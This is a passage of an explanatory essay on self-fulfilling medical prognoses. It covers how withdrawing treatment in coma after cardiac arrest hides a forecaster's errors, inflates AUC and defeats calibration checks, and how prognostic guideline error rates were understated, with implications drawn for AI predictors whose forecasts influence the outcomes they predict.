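# Self-fulfilling medical prognosis as evidence about AI predictors that influence the outcomes they forecast

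## How a prognosis can bring about the outcome it predicts

A self-fulfilling forecast helps cause the outcome it predicts through the actions of those who receive it. In medicine, the forecast is a prognosis, a judgement about how a patient's illness will turn out. The best-known cases come from intensive care, where doctors judge that a patient will not recover and stop life-sustaining treatment. The patient then dies, so the prognosis looks correct even if the patient would have recovered with continued treatment. AI forecasts can influence events in the same way, and medicine offers decades of evidence on how this influence hides a forecaster's mistakes.

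### The case of Hans

*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) describes a fictional 62-year-old patient, Hans, who has a sudden cardiac arrest that starves his brain of oxygen. A team resuscitates him, and he enters intensive care in a coma. Over the next few days, his doctors run tests that point to severe brain damage. They expect that Hans, if he regained consciousness at all, would have a lasting disorder of consciousness and an extremely poor quality of life. After talking with his family, they withdraw life-sustaining therapy, such as mechanical ventilation, expecting him to die without it. Hans dies, and the prognosis looks correct.

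The prognosis may well have been correct. Checking it would require knowing Hans's counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened to him under a different decision. If 4 of 50 patients like Hans would have recovered on continued treatment, no hospital record contains those 4 recoveries. Mertens and colleagues call a self-fulfilling prognosis "transformative" when it changes the outcome, and "operative" when the patient would have done badly anyway and the prognosis only determined how that happened. Patient records look the same in both cases.

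### From one death to the next guideline

Hans's death also becomes evidence about the tests that his doctors used, and this is how one possible mistake can spread to other patients:

1. A sign or a score appears. For Hans it was a set of tests. Elsewhere it may be an outcome prediction model, a statistical model or score that estimates a patient's chance of a given outcome from facts known beforehand: a 92% chance of a poor outcome, say, given the patient's age and the length of the arrest.
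2. The doctors turn the sign or score into a forecast that the patient will not recover.
3. The doctors and the family decide to withdraw treatment. **An error in the forecast becomes invisible at this step**, because only continued treatment could have exposed it.
4. The patient dies.
5. The hospital records a poor outcome after a test result that predicted one.
6. Researchers who study the test count the case as a success.
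7. The authors of the next guideline read the study and recommend the test with more confidence, and doctors rely on it more heavily when the next patient arrives.

Self-fulfilling prognoses can distort the evaluation of a new test even when researchers hide its results from the treating doctors. Those doctors still withdraw treatment based on older tests, so the researchers compare the new test's predictions with deaths that the older tests helped to cause. Often researchers do not hide the results. Mertens and colleagues cite a review in which only 9 of 73 studies of prognosis in coma reported keeping the treating doctors unaware of the research results. When doctors can see the results of an experimental bedside monitor, those results can influence the decision to withdraw treatment, and the patient's death is then counted as evidence that the monitor was accurate.

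Training a model on past outcomes can also make a prognosis self-fulfilling. A hospital that uses a test for years collects a large set of readings paired with outcomes, which a developer can use to train a better model. But every patient with a poor prognosis and no further treatment appears in that set with a poor outcome, so the model learns the earlier doctors' judgements along with the biology. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* raises this worry about AI systems that judge whether treatment is futile, and suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. Doing so leaves less usable data.

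Even without any retraining, a doctor who has repeatedly acted on a test and never seen it fail may come to trust it more, although the lack of observed failures gives no information about the test. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, a philosophical analysis, calls mistaken predictions that make themselves come true "errors without error signals".

Wrongly optimistic prognoses are easy to see, because treatment continues and the patient then does badly. These cases are distressing, and Mertens and colleagues argue that they may push doctors towards pessimism, since wrongly pessimistic prognoses create no comparable pressure towards optimism. This seems plausible, but the argument is based on incentives, not on measurements of what doctors do.

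### What the usual measures record

A hypothetical example shows how withdrawing treatment affects the statistics. Suppose 100 patients are in a coma after cardiac arrest, and 40 of them would have a good outcome if doctors continued treatment for everyone. A test is positive, meaning it predicts a poor outcome, for 46 of the 60 patients who would do badly and 4 of the 40 who would do well. A model built on the test gives the 50 patients who test positive a 92% chance of a poor outcome and the other 50 a 28% chance.

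- The false positive rate of a test of poor prognosis is the share of patients with a good outcome whom the test had marked as hopeless. Here it is 4 in 40, or 10%.
- Discrimination is how well a model ranks those who have the outcome above those who do not. Researchers usually report it as the AUC, for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Here it is 0.83.
- Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, so that events given 20% happen 20% of the time. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, treats it as the basic requirement for a valid probabilistic forecast. Here it is perfect, since 46 of the 50 patients given 92% would do badly, as would 14 of the 50 given 28%.

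Now suppose that doctors withdraw treatment from all 50 patients with a positive result, and that all 50 die.

| | Doctors treat everyone | Doctors withdraw treatment after a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcomes | 40 | 36 |
| False positive rate | 10% (4 of 40) | 0% (0 of 36) |
| AUC | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Poor outcomes among patients given 92% | 92% (46 of 50) | 100% (50 of 50) |

Four more patients have died, yet the test now appears to make no false positive errors and the model appears to discriminate better. Only calibration has worsened, and the change is misleading because it makes the 92% forecast look too low. A team that updated the model on these records would raise the forecast to 100%.

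### Self-defeating forecasts, and harm

Some forecasts are instead self-defeating, meaning they prompt action that prevents the outcome they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares two hospital models. One predicts which patients will soon return to hospital after discharge, and a high score triggers follow-up care that may keep the patient at home. The other predicts death, and a high score may lead doctors to withdraw treatment.

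In extreme cases, a self-defeating forecast is inaccurate whatever probability the forecaster gives. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a stylised example from Covid-19. If the forecast probability of many infections is above one half, the government imposes social distancing and infections stay low. Otherwise, the government does nothing and infections soar.

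When a prediction defeats itself, the forecaster can at least see that it failed. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* illustrates this with an imaginary police force whose crime-forecasting software has a bug, so that it picks "hotspots" more or less at random. The software is equally bad in two precincts, but their captains respond to it differently. One sends extra patrols to the hotspots. The patrols record extra crime there, so the software seems to work. The other captain, who wants to spare the officers stress, sends them away from the hotspots. Recorded crime falls there, and this captain learns that something is wrong.

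However, a good forecast can look wrong because people acted on it. If a readmission model gives 100 patients a 40% risk each, and the hospital uses those scores to provide follow-up care that cuts the number who return from 40 to 20, the model will look badly calibrated.

Whether a forecast fulfils itself is a separate question from whether it does harm. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues define the two properties separately in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023). They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it to choose treatments. They call it harmful if some group of patients does worse than under the previous treatment policy, meaning the written or habitual rule for which patients receive a treatment.

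Suppose a treatment helps everyone, and a hospital that used to give it to all patients starts withholding it from those with poor predicted survival. Those patients die sooner, the survival gap between them and patients with good predicted survival widens, and the model's AUC rises. The gap and the AUC also increase if a hospital that used to give the treatment to nobody starts offering it to patients with good predicted survival, because those patients live longer. Both models are self-fulfilling by this definition, but only the first hospital has harmed anyone. We therefore cannot tell from a rising AUC whether a model has caused harm unless we also know what doctors did before, a point that van Amsterdam and colleagues develop into formal results.

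### When withdrawal is still the right decision

Mertens and colleagues think the decision to let Hans die may have been highly reasonable, even though it fulfilled the prognosis. Patients care about more than survival, and some would rather die than live on without awareness or with very severe disability.

The same forecast can favor continuing treatment for one patient and withdrawing it for another, depending on how each values survival with severe impairment. Suppose that continued treatment offers a 5% chance of good recovery, a 30% chance of survival with severe impairment and a 65% chance of death. A patient who values good recovery at 1, death at 0 and severe impairment at −0.5 faces an average value of 0.05 − 0.15 = −0.10 from continuing, which is worse than the 0 from withdrawal. Another patient, who values severe impairment at 0, the same as death, gets +0.05 and has a reason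 to continue.

The calculation depends on the 5% being right, so the feedback loop matters even to people who accept withdrawal in principle. If the figure comes from records in which doctors withdrew treatment early, the true chance of recovery with continued treatment may be higher. Continuing to treat patients with a poor prognosis would test this, but if the prognosis is credible, it risks bringing about the kind of survival those patients wanted to avoid. Mertens and colleagues conclude that good care often requires withdrawing treatment, even though this destroys the evidence of whether the patient would have recovered. They ask doctors to acknowledge their part in resolving the uncertainty and to be open about it with families.

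### Where the idea comes from

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes a sound bank in 1932 that fails because depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their savings. Merton's definition requires a belief that is false at first and becomes true because people act on it. He warned of a "reign of error", in which the prophet cites the outcome as proof of having been right from the start. He also mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", but set it aside. The medical usage is broader, since a prognosis can fulfil itself even if it was never false.

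Half a century later, the doctor and sociologist Nicholas Christakis drew on interviews with scores of physicians and a search of medical textbooks in *Death Foretold* (1999), which examined how doctors make prognoses and why they are reluctant to. His companion essay in *Prognostication and Bioethics* (1999) reports that by one measure 73% of physicians believed that favourable predictions can help bring about good outcomes, and 61% believed that unfavourable predictions can help bring about bad ones. They thought a grim prediction might depress patients or weaken their commitment to treatment, or might lead doctors to neglect them or withdraw life support. Some suspected that the prediction itself had a quasi-magical effect. The survey measured belief, so it cannot show how often any of this happens. Withdrawing life support is the mechanism with the clearest causal path, and most of the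 evidence on coma concerns it.

Economists discussed the problem before Merton named it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Machine-learning researchers took it up much later. Since a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues, they have used the term "performative prediction" for cases where publishing or using a prediction changes what it predicts. The term covers both self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts.

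### Why medicine is a useful place to look

For a forecast to fulfil itself, someone has to believe it and act on it, and that action has to make the predicted outcome more likely. Intensive care meets these conditions unusually well. Christakis points out that seriously ill patients depend on their doctors' expertise, which gives doctors power over them. The people who receive a prognosis can also act on it decisively, by withdrawing life-sustaining therapy. According to Mertens and colleagues, such withdrawal is the main cause of death among patients in a coma after cardiac arrest who survive the first 24 hours.

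There are also many cases. The American Heart Association's *Part 11* (2025), a guideline on care after cardiac arrest, says that cardiac arrest affects up to 700,000 people a year in the United States. Mertens and colleagues put immediate deaths at nine in ten, which would still leave up to about 70,000 patients a year. Hospitals record whether these patients live or die, and often when and why doctors stopped treatment. Researchers can therefore compare many similar patients whose doctors made different decisions, which is rarely possible when a government asks an AI forecaster about a single war or election.

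## Mathematical results: discrimination can improve while patients are harmed

In a 2025 paper in *Patterns*, van Amsterdam and colleagues proved their results about self-fulfilling models for a deliberately simple hypothetical hospital. Because it is simple, readers can follow each group of patients and see why the AUC improves when their care gets worse.

### The hospital in the proof

Patients in this hospital differ in one recorded feature with two values, such as a slow-growing or fast-growing tumour. Each patient is either treated or not, and the outcome either happens or does not. Before they have the model, doctors treat either every patient or none. Afterwards they follow a threshold policy, treating a patient only if the forecast probability of the outcome is above a fixed cut-off. When the outcome is desirable, such as surviving for a year, this means treating the patients with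 the best prospects, as a hospital might when ventilators are scarce. Doctors treat the patients at highest risk if the outcome is a heart attack.

The old policy was the same for everyone and the new one is not, so treatment changes for exactly one of the two groups. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when a model is self-fulfilling (its AUC does not fall) and when it is harmful (some group does worse than before):

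- The model is self-fulfilling if, in both groups, the treatment raises the probability of the predicted outcome or leaves it unchanged. If the treatment lowers that probability in both groups, the AUC falls.
- The model is harmful if the hospital stops a treatment that was helping a group, or starts one that hurts it.

A hospital meets both conditions if it used to treat everyone and now withholds a beneficial treatment from patients with poor predicted survival. Neither condition depends on how accurate the model was on past patients, so good results on historical records, even records from other hospitals, cannot establish that acting on the forecasts will help.

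The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher survival forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. It rises in this case because doctors withhold a beneficial treatment from patients with poor forecasts, so all the extra deaths are among patients whom the model had already ranked low. These patients' low forecasts would have counted as ranking errors if they had survived, but count as successes because they died.

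### The radiotherapy example

The paper illustrates this with a cancer centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to patients with end-stage disease. The therapy has side effects, and experts advise the centre to treat fewer people. It decides to treat only the patients with the longest expected survival, assuming that the side effects are justifiable for them. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate. Fast-growing tumours are more aggressive, so patients with them get lower forecasts and do not receive the therapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, and in the example the therapy does nothing for slow-growing ones.

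With invented numbers, suppose that the centre sees 100 patients of each kind.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow growers treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| All survivors | 100 of 200 | 80 of 200 |
| Share of survivors with the higher forecast | 60/100 = 0.60 | 60/80 = 0.75 |
| Share of deaths with the lower forecast | 60/100 = 0.60 | 80/120 = 0.67 |
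| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

When a model gives only two different forecasts, the AUC is the average of the two shares in the table, as van Amsterdam and colleagues show in their appendix. The AUC is (0.60 + 0.60)/2 = 0.60 before deployment and (0.75 + 0.67)/2 = 0.71 afterwards, so the model appears to discriminate clearly better even though twenty more patients have died.

The centre could have halved the number of treatments without losing anyone by treating only the fast growers. The model correctly predicted who would live longest, but the centre needed to know who would live longer *because of* the therapy, and a survival forecast does not contain that information. Doctors use real scores for the same purpose as the invented one. For example, they use the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor predicted outcome.

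### How retraining removes the warning

Calibration does reveal the problem at first. The model learned from records in which everyone received radiotherapy, so it predicts 60% survival for patients with slow-growing tumors and 40% for those with fast-growing ones. Once the patients with fast-growing tumors no longer receive radiotherapy, only 20% of them survive. The difference of 20 percentage points between their predicted and actual survival is the harm done by withholding treatment.

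However, the usual response to a badly calibrated model is to update it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that many proposals for monitoring medical AI recommend exactly this. A model retrained on the new records gives fast growers a 20% chance. If the cut-off for treatment is 50%, they still go without, and next year 20% of them survive again. The retrained model is perfectly calibrated and has an AUC of 0.71. Its average squared error is 0.20, compared with 0.24 for the original model when everyone had treatment. **Every standard measure has improved, the harmful policy is still in place, and the only number that pointed to the harm has gone.**

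Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, call this "naive updating". The first score estimates a patient's risk. Its replacement estimates the risk of a patient whose doctors have already acted on the first score, which is a different quantity. Naive updating treats the old score's errors as if the disease or the patients had changed, when the doctors' actions caused them. The two explanations can be hard to distinguish in practice because both produce the same mismatch between forecasts and outcomes. Liley and colleagues think that distinguishing them will generally require observing patients more often, for example after doctors intervene as well as before.

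Liley and colleagues assume that a higher predicted risk brings more help, the opposite of the cancer centre's practice. In their simplest example, a risk assessment prompts widespread flu vaccination, flu becomes rarer, and a naive update then makes vaccination look unnecessary. With repeated updates, the scores can alternate indefinitely. Suppose that a group has a 50% risk without help and a 10% risk with it, and that doctors help anyone whose score is above 30%. The first score is 50%, so doctors step in. The second is 10%, so they stop, and the third is 50% again. If doctors respond less sharply to changes in the score, Liley and colleagues show that the scores can instead settle at a value that matches the risk after doctors have acted on it, though this generally does not produce the best outcomes for patients. They also show that a better method of fitting the model can lead to worse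 measured performance, which might persuade a hospital to keep an inferior score.

When scores swing in this way, the untreated risk reappears in the records every other round. The radiotherapy example has no such correction, because patients with a low forecast go untreated and their survival stays low. Later records contain no sign that patients with fast-growing tumors used to do better.

### Stable points

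Perdomo and colleagues, who introduced performative prediction in a 2020 paper, call a model like the retrained one *performatively stable*. Such a model is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. It is the machine-learning counterpart of a self-consistent forecast, one that is still correct after people have acted on it. Anyone can check for stability by collecting data while the model is in use, fitting a new model to that data and seeing whether it does any better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data that a stable model generates can never show that a different model would fit better.

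There may be more than one stable point. Suppose the cancer centre uses a cut-off of 30% instead of 50%. If its model was trained on records in which everyone had radiotherapy, it forecasts 40% survival for fast growers. That is above the cut-off, so they receive treatment and 40% survive. A second centre has identical patients, but its model was trained on records in which fast growers had no radiotherapy. It forecasts 20% survival for them, so they get no treatment and 20% survive. Both models are perfectly calibrated, and retraining changes neither. The second has the higher AUC and the lower squared error, but 20 more patients die at its centre, so a buyer who compared the models on those two measures would choose the worse one. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) similarly shows that when a programme uses a model to pick people for outreach, choosing the model on squared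 error or AUC alone does not maximise the programme's benefit.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, prove that a stable model can be the worst one available. They judge models by *performative risk*, the error (or other loss) that a model incurs on the data its own use produces. In one version of their example, a model has a single adjustable number θ, and using the model produces data with the value z = 0.75θ. The loss is θ²/2 − θz. Retraining on data z sets θ equal to z, so each round multiplies θ by 0.75 and the model approaches zero, its only stable point. But on the data it produces itself, a model's loss is θ²/2 − 0.75θ² = −0.25θ², which is highest at zero, so each round of retraining brings the model closer to the worst one.

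Simply minimising performative risk instead can also favour the more harmful model. If the loss is squared error, the second cancer centre's model has the lower performative risk, 0.20 against 0.24, because deaths that are more certain are easier to predict. The ranking reverses only if the loss counts deaths. Perdomo points out in the 2025 paper that developers are free to choose such a loss, which rewards good outcomes instead of accurate forecasts.

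The same paper shows that calibration guarantees little once forecasts influence events. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, however strongly they affect outcomes, but those predictions may be useless. Suppose an event is certain to happen if the forecast is above 50%, cannot happen if it is below 50%, and has a 50% chance if it is exactly 50%. Someone who always forecasts 50% is perfectly calibrated but explains none of the variation in outcomes, although a forecast of 100% would be right every time. An observer who saw only the 50% forecasts and the outcomes would have no reason to suspect that the forecasts had any influence.

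All these comparisons are between one model and another. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) observe in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* that the 2020 framework does not include the option of using no model, so it cannot define the effect of deploying one. That effect is what matters to the patients with fast-growing tumours, and measuring it requires keeping the records from before the model was deployed.

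### Why staying calibrated is not a good sign

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated on historical records and remains calibrated after deployment, then it changed no decision that affected patients' outcomes.

The proof is short. If the model is calibrated both on the old records and afterwards, its forecast for each group equals both the group's old outcome rate and its new one, so the rate has not changed. The change in a group's rate is the change in its treatment multiplied by the effect of that treatment, so one of the two must be zero: either doctors treat the group as they did before, or the treatment makes no difference to it. In the radiotherapy example, the 40% forecast for fast growers could stay calibrated only if the centre kept treating them or if radiotherapy had no effect on their outcomes.

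A hospital that requires its models to stay calibrated is therefore selecting for models that have no effect. The retrained radiotherapy model would pass because the harmful change came a year earlier. It was trained on records in which patients with fast-growing tumors already went untreated, and its use leaves them untreated, so it changes nothing from the previous year.

### Models that look worse because they helped

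The AUC can also fall when a model helps patients. Suppose a clinic has never prescribed cholesterol-lowering drugs, and a model divides its patients into 100 at high risk of a heart attack and 100 at low risk. Without drugs, 30 high-risk patients and 10 low-risk patients have a heart attack. The model gives the higher risk to 30 of the 40 patients who have a heart attack and the lower risk to 90 of the 160 who do not, so its AUC is (0.75 + 0.56)/2 = 0.66. The clinic then starts treating the high-risk group, and the drugs halve that group's heart attacks to 15. The two shares are now 15 of 25 and 90 of 175, so the AUC drops to 0.56. Treatment guided by the model has prevented 15 heart attacks, but the model now appears little better than chance. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call this "beneficial self-defeating" and warn that a hospital monitoring the AUC might withdraw a model that was helping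 its patients.

They combine the possibilities in a table for interpreting a change in AUC, which is rearranged here.

| Whom doctors now treat | Earlier policy | If the AUC rose | If the AUC fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high predicted risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
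| Patients at high predicted risk | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The same reasoning applies to every row. A higher AUC means the two groups' outcomes have moved further apart, so either the group with the better prognosis has improved or the other has deteriorated. We can tell which happened from the earlier policy, because it identifies the group whose treatment changed. The radiotherapy example is in the first row and the heart-attack example is in the last.

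Van Amsterdam and colleagues intend the table for working out whether a model already in use caused harm. They do not recommend it for evaluating new models, for which they would prefer a randomised comparison.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The table assumes there are only two groups of patients, and it can give the wrong answer with three. Suppose a hospital treats everyone, and survival is 60% among the 20 patients with the best prognosis, 55% among 100 in the middle and 50% among 100 with the worst. The hospital then restricts treatment to the first 20. Survival in the last group stays at 50% because the treatment wasn't helping them, but survival in the middle group falls from 55% to 10%, so 45 more patients die. The AUC also falls, from 0.53 to 0.37, because the model now ranks the middle group above the last group, which survives far more often. According to the first row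 of the table, this change was beneficial. The numbers are extreme, but they meet the theorem's condition on treatment effects because the treatment never hurts anyone. Most real models use many features and give many different forecasts, and van Amsterdam and colleagues leave those cases to future work.

A uniform earlier policy is also unusual, because doctors generally treat some patients and not others. If they had been treating half of each group, a threshold policy would give more treatment to one group and less to the other. The AUC could then rise because the first group did better, the second did worse, or both. In the simple hospital, harm to one group worsens the average outcome because the other group's outcomes stay the same, but here the first group's gain could offset the second group's loss.

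The cut-off may also change, and doctors may use a model differently from how its developers intended. In pharmaphorum's *Why relying on AI outcome models may not be a good idea*, a trade-press report on the paper, the medical informatics specialist Ewen Harrison describes a tool that predicts recovery after knee replacement. Doctors plan to use it to find patients who need intensive rehabilitation. But places are scarce and expensive, so doctors give them to the patients with the best predicted recovery instead. The others get fewer physiotherapy sessions and recover slowly, as predicted. The software is the same under both plans, so judging its safety requires knowing how doctors will use it.

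The proof also compares a single "before" with a single "after", so it can miss harm that develops later. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, a 2025 review, considers a rule that denies ECMO (treatment with a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body) to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. The rule might exclude people who have had stem-cell transplants. That may be reasonable at first, but if ECMO improves enough to save some of them, a hospital that never offers it to them will not find out.

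The definition of harm covers only the predicted outcome. The patients with fast-growing tumours who no longer received radiotherapy avoided its side effects, and a full assessment would have to weigh that benefit against the 20 deaths.

To see whether the effect needs unusual circumstances, van Amsterdam and colleagues modelled the simple hospital under nearly 5,000 combinations of assumptions. They varied the size of the groups, the difference in prognosis between them, the strength of the treatment and how much its effect differed between groups. The largest basic treatment effect they tried would raise a 38% chance of the outcome to about 60%. Harmful self-fulfilling models appeared without extreme treatment effects or large differences in effect between groups. They also appeared when the treatment helped one group and hurt the other, where the theorem gives no guarantee either way.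 In some combinations the AUC rose by more than 0.1, about as much as in the radiotherapy example and enough for a hospital to notice and welcome.

These calculations suggest that the problem is more than a mathematical curiosity, but they cannot show how common it is. The researchers chose the combinations themselves, without using patient data, so the proportion of harmful combinations is not an estimate of the proportion of harmful models in hospitals.

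## Hospital cohorts: how error rates near zero were produced

Most evidence about tests for poor prognosis comes from cohort studies, in which researchers follow a group of patients from a test to an outcome. They usually report the test's false positive rate with a 95% confidence interval, a range that shows how far chance alone might have moved the result. In 2006 the leading American guideline on coma after cardiac arrest put the rate for several tests at 0%, with an interval of 0% to 3%.

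### A 5% error rate that a study reports as zero

Suppose researchers study 200 comatose patients, 100 of whom would recover if doctors continued treatment. A test marks 5 of those 100 as hopeless, so its true false positive rate is 5%. If doctors withdraw treatment from everyone the test marks, none of those 5 recovers. The researchers see 95 recoveries, all in unmarked patients, and report a false positive rate of 0%. The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is only about 3.8%, which is below the true rate.

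A larger study makes this worse. With 2,000 patients and the same test, the researchers would see 950 recoveries, again with no marked patient among them, and the interval would end at about 0.4%. The interval accounts for chance in which patients entered the study, but not for the recoveries that withdrawal prevented, and the number of those grows in proportion to the sample.

A rate slightly above zero can be just as misleading. If doctors withdraw treatment from 4 of the 5 marked patients who would have recovered and keep treating the fifth, the researchers see 1 marked patient among 96 recoveries and report an error rate of 1%. In general, if the true rate is *f* and doctors withdraw treatment from a share *w* of marked patients, the measured rate is *f*(1 − *w*)/(1 − *fw*). The formula assumes that doctors choose whom to keep treating without any sense of who would recover. If they can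 partly tell, they will keep treating more of the patients whom the test got wrong, and the measured rate will be closer to the true rate.

### Cardiac arrest, from 1985 to the 2006 guideline

*Predicting outcome from hypoxic-ischemic coma* (Levy et al., 1985) followed 210 patients whose brains had been short of oxygen, for example because of a cardiac arrest. Within a year, 13% had regained independent function at some point. None of the 52 patients whose pupils did not react to light at the first examination ever regained independence.

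None of 52 is less decisive than it sounds, because the false positive rate counts errors among the patients who recovered, and there were only about 27 of those. With zero errors in 27 patients, the confidence interval still reaches about 13%. Another of Levy's rules, which combined poor movement with poor eye movements at 24 hours, picked out 93 patients, one of whom regained independence.

Other doctors objected quickly. In *Predicting the Outcome From Hypoxic-Ischemic Coma*, a letter to the journal that had published the study, Jorgensen and Rosenberg (1986) noted that a Dr Black had already expressed major reservations about applying the scheme, partly because it came from data analysed in retrospect. They then listed further flaws in the method.

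Two decades later the American Academy of Neurology published a guideline, which it calls a practice parameter. Wijdicks, Hijdra and colleagues (2006), in *Practice parameter*, called the prognosis "invariably poor" in comatose patients who, three days after the arrest, had any one of these signs:

- no reaction of the pupils to light
- no corneal reflex, the blink when something touches the eye
- no movement in response to pain, or only a stiff straightening of the limbs known as an extensor response.

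They gave this advice their highest grade, A, and gave a B to a blood marker and a test of the brain's electrical response. The American Academy of Neurology's press release, *Guideline Helps Predict Outcome in Comatose Survivors after CPR* (2006), announced that certain tests could predict a poor outcome "with great accuracy". The guideline's official summary lists potential harms as "Not stated".

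The grading scale helps explain the confidence placed in this evidence. A study could be rated Class I, the highest class, only if whoever judged the patients' outcomes did not know the test results. The scale did not require this of the doctors who decided whether to continue treatment, so a study could be Class I even if those doctors had withdrawn treatment because of the test results. The guideline also counted death from any cause as a poor outcome.

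### The wrong denominator

Sandroni and D'Arrigo (2017), in *Neurologic Prognostication*, compare the 2006 figures with those from a later European review. The false positive rates below are for signs on day three, with 95% intervals in brackets. Doctors lowered the body temperature of "cooled" patients after the arrest to protect the brain.

| Sign | 2006 guideline | Later review, patients not cooled | Later review, cooled patients |
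|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils do not react to light | 0% (0–3) | 0% (0–8) | 0% (0–2) |
| No corneal reflex | 0% (0–3) | 5% (0–25) | 4% (1–7) |
| Absent or extensor response to pain | 0% (0–3) | 27% (12–48) | Similar |

The pupil sign has remained reliable, but the motor sign has not, even though it had the guideline's strongest grade. If the 27% figure is right, the motor sign would wrongly indicate a poor outcome for more than a quarter of the patients who later recover.

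Sandroni and D'Arrigo attribute much of the discrepancy to a calculation error. Some of the studies behind the guideline divided the number of errors by the number of patients with a positive test instead of the number who recovered. If 7 of 26 patients who recover have a sign, and so do 180 patients who do badly, the false positive rate is 7 in 26, or 27%. Dividing by everyone with the sign gives 7 in 187, or under 4%. The mistake understates the rate most when a sign is common among patients who do badly, as the motor sign is.

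The same mistake seems to have made the confidence interval for the pupil sign too narrow. Young (2009), in *Neurologic Prognosis after Cardiac Arrest*, reports that all 108 patients with unreactive pupils on day three had poor outcomes, and gives a false positive rate of 0% with an interval of 0–3%. That interval fits zero errors among the 108 patients who tested positive, but a false positive rate should be calculated among the patients who had good outcomes.

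*Prediction of poor outcome within the first 3 days of postanoxic coma* (Zandbergen, Hijdra and colleagues, 2006) used the non-standard definition and was among the largest studies. It enrolled 407 patients in 32 intensive care units, and 87% had a poor outcome. The later figure of 27% for the motor sign in patients who were not cooled also comes from this study. A larger denominator can lower an error rate but not to zero, so something else, perhaps a different definition of recovery, must also have contributed to the guideline's 0%.

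Withdrawal therefore did not hide all of the motor sign's errors. Some patients recovered and researchers recorded it, but the summary figure did not reflect those cases.

### Recoveries among cooled patients

Cooling became common after two randomised trials in 2002 reported that it improved survival and neurological outcome. The studies behind the 2006 guideline predated that change, so researchers began to retest the criteria. Al Thenayan and colleagues published one of the first such studies, of 37 cooled patients, in 2008. Young reports that 14 of them had an absent or extensor motor response on day three, and that 2 of the 14 regained awareness on day six. Sandroni and D'Arrigo cite nine further studies of cooled patients with motor-sign error rates close to the 27% in the table, including a 2010 prospective study by Rossetti and colleagues. Bouwes and colleagues followed 391 cooled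 patients in ten Dutch medical centres and concluded that decisions to withdraw treatment might need to come later (HealthDay, *Care protocol for comatose patients may need revision*, 2012).

It is tempting to read these recoveries as the old hidden errors coming to light, but they could have arisen in at least three ways:

1. The error is new. Cooled patients receive sedatives, and often drugs that paralyse the muscles, so a patient may fail to move because of the drugs. Sandroni and D'Arrigo found that only a few studies reported stopping sedation before the examination, and that none used an objective measurement to rule out leftover paralysis.
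2. The treatment is better. If cooling protects the brain, some patients with a bad sign on day three will now recover who would not have done so before, and the old figure may have been right for its time.
3. The error is old, and doctors can now see it. Those who doubted whether the criteria applied to cooled patients may have waited longer before withdrawing treatment, and so given patients time to wake up.

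The recoveries look the same in the records whichever explanation is right, so the best evidence comes from patients who were not cooled. Their error rate for the motor sign was already about 27%, so cooling and its drugs cannot account for most of the gap between the guideline and later estimates. The rates for the corneal reflex are also close, at 5% and 4%, though the 5% figure comes from a single small sample. Cooling probably caused some new errors, and it also gave researchers a reason to recheck a figure that had been too low from the start.

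### A blood marker with a moving threshold

Neuron-specific enolase (NSE) is a protein that leaks into the blood from damaged nerve cells. The 2006 guideline reported a false positive rate of 0% (0–3%) for NSE levels above 33 micrograms per litre in the first three days. Young attributes this result to a single study of 231 patients.

In *Serial measurement of neuron specific enolase improves prognostication in cardiac arrest patients*, Storm, Nee and colleagues (2012) noted that some of the 97 cooled patients in their earlier sample had recovered well with neuron specific enolase (NSE) levels of up to 80. In a new group of 35, no patient who recovered had a level above about 57 at 72 hours. But only 11 patients recovered, so the confidence interval for the false positive rate extends from zero to about 28%. The treating doctors also knew the NSE results, and of the 19 patients who died,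 11 died after doctors withdrew treatment. Storm and colleagues acknowledged the risk of a self-fulfilling prophecy, but said that doctors at their hospital never based withdrawal on blood markers alone.

A zero-error threshold is unusually sensitive to withdrawal of treatment because it depends on the one patient with the highest level who still recovers. If doctors stop treating people with high levels, that patient may never appear in the data, and the threshold comes out too low. Sandroni and D'Arrigo found zero-error thresholds at 48 hours that ranged from 25 to 151.5.

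Laboratory methods, timing and the cause of the arrest could explain some of this sixfold range. But Tirschwell (2006), in the commentary *Optimizing neurologic prognosis after cardiac arrest*, pointed out that studies with more patients in a vegetative state at follow-up also reported the highest thresholds. This pattern fits hidden errors, because vegetative survivors and late recoveries in patients with high levels are both more common where doctors continue treatment. The commentary appeared less than four months after the guideline.

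### How wrong could the most trusted test be?

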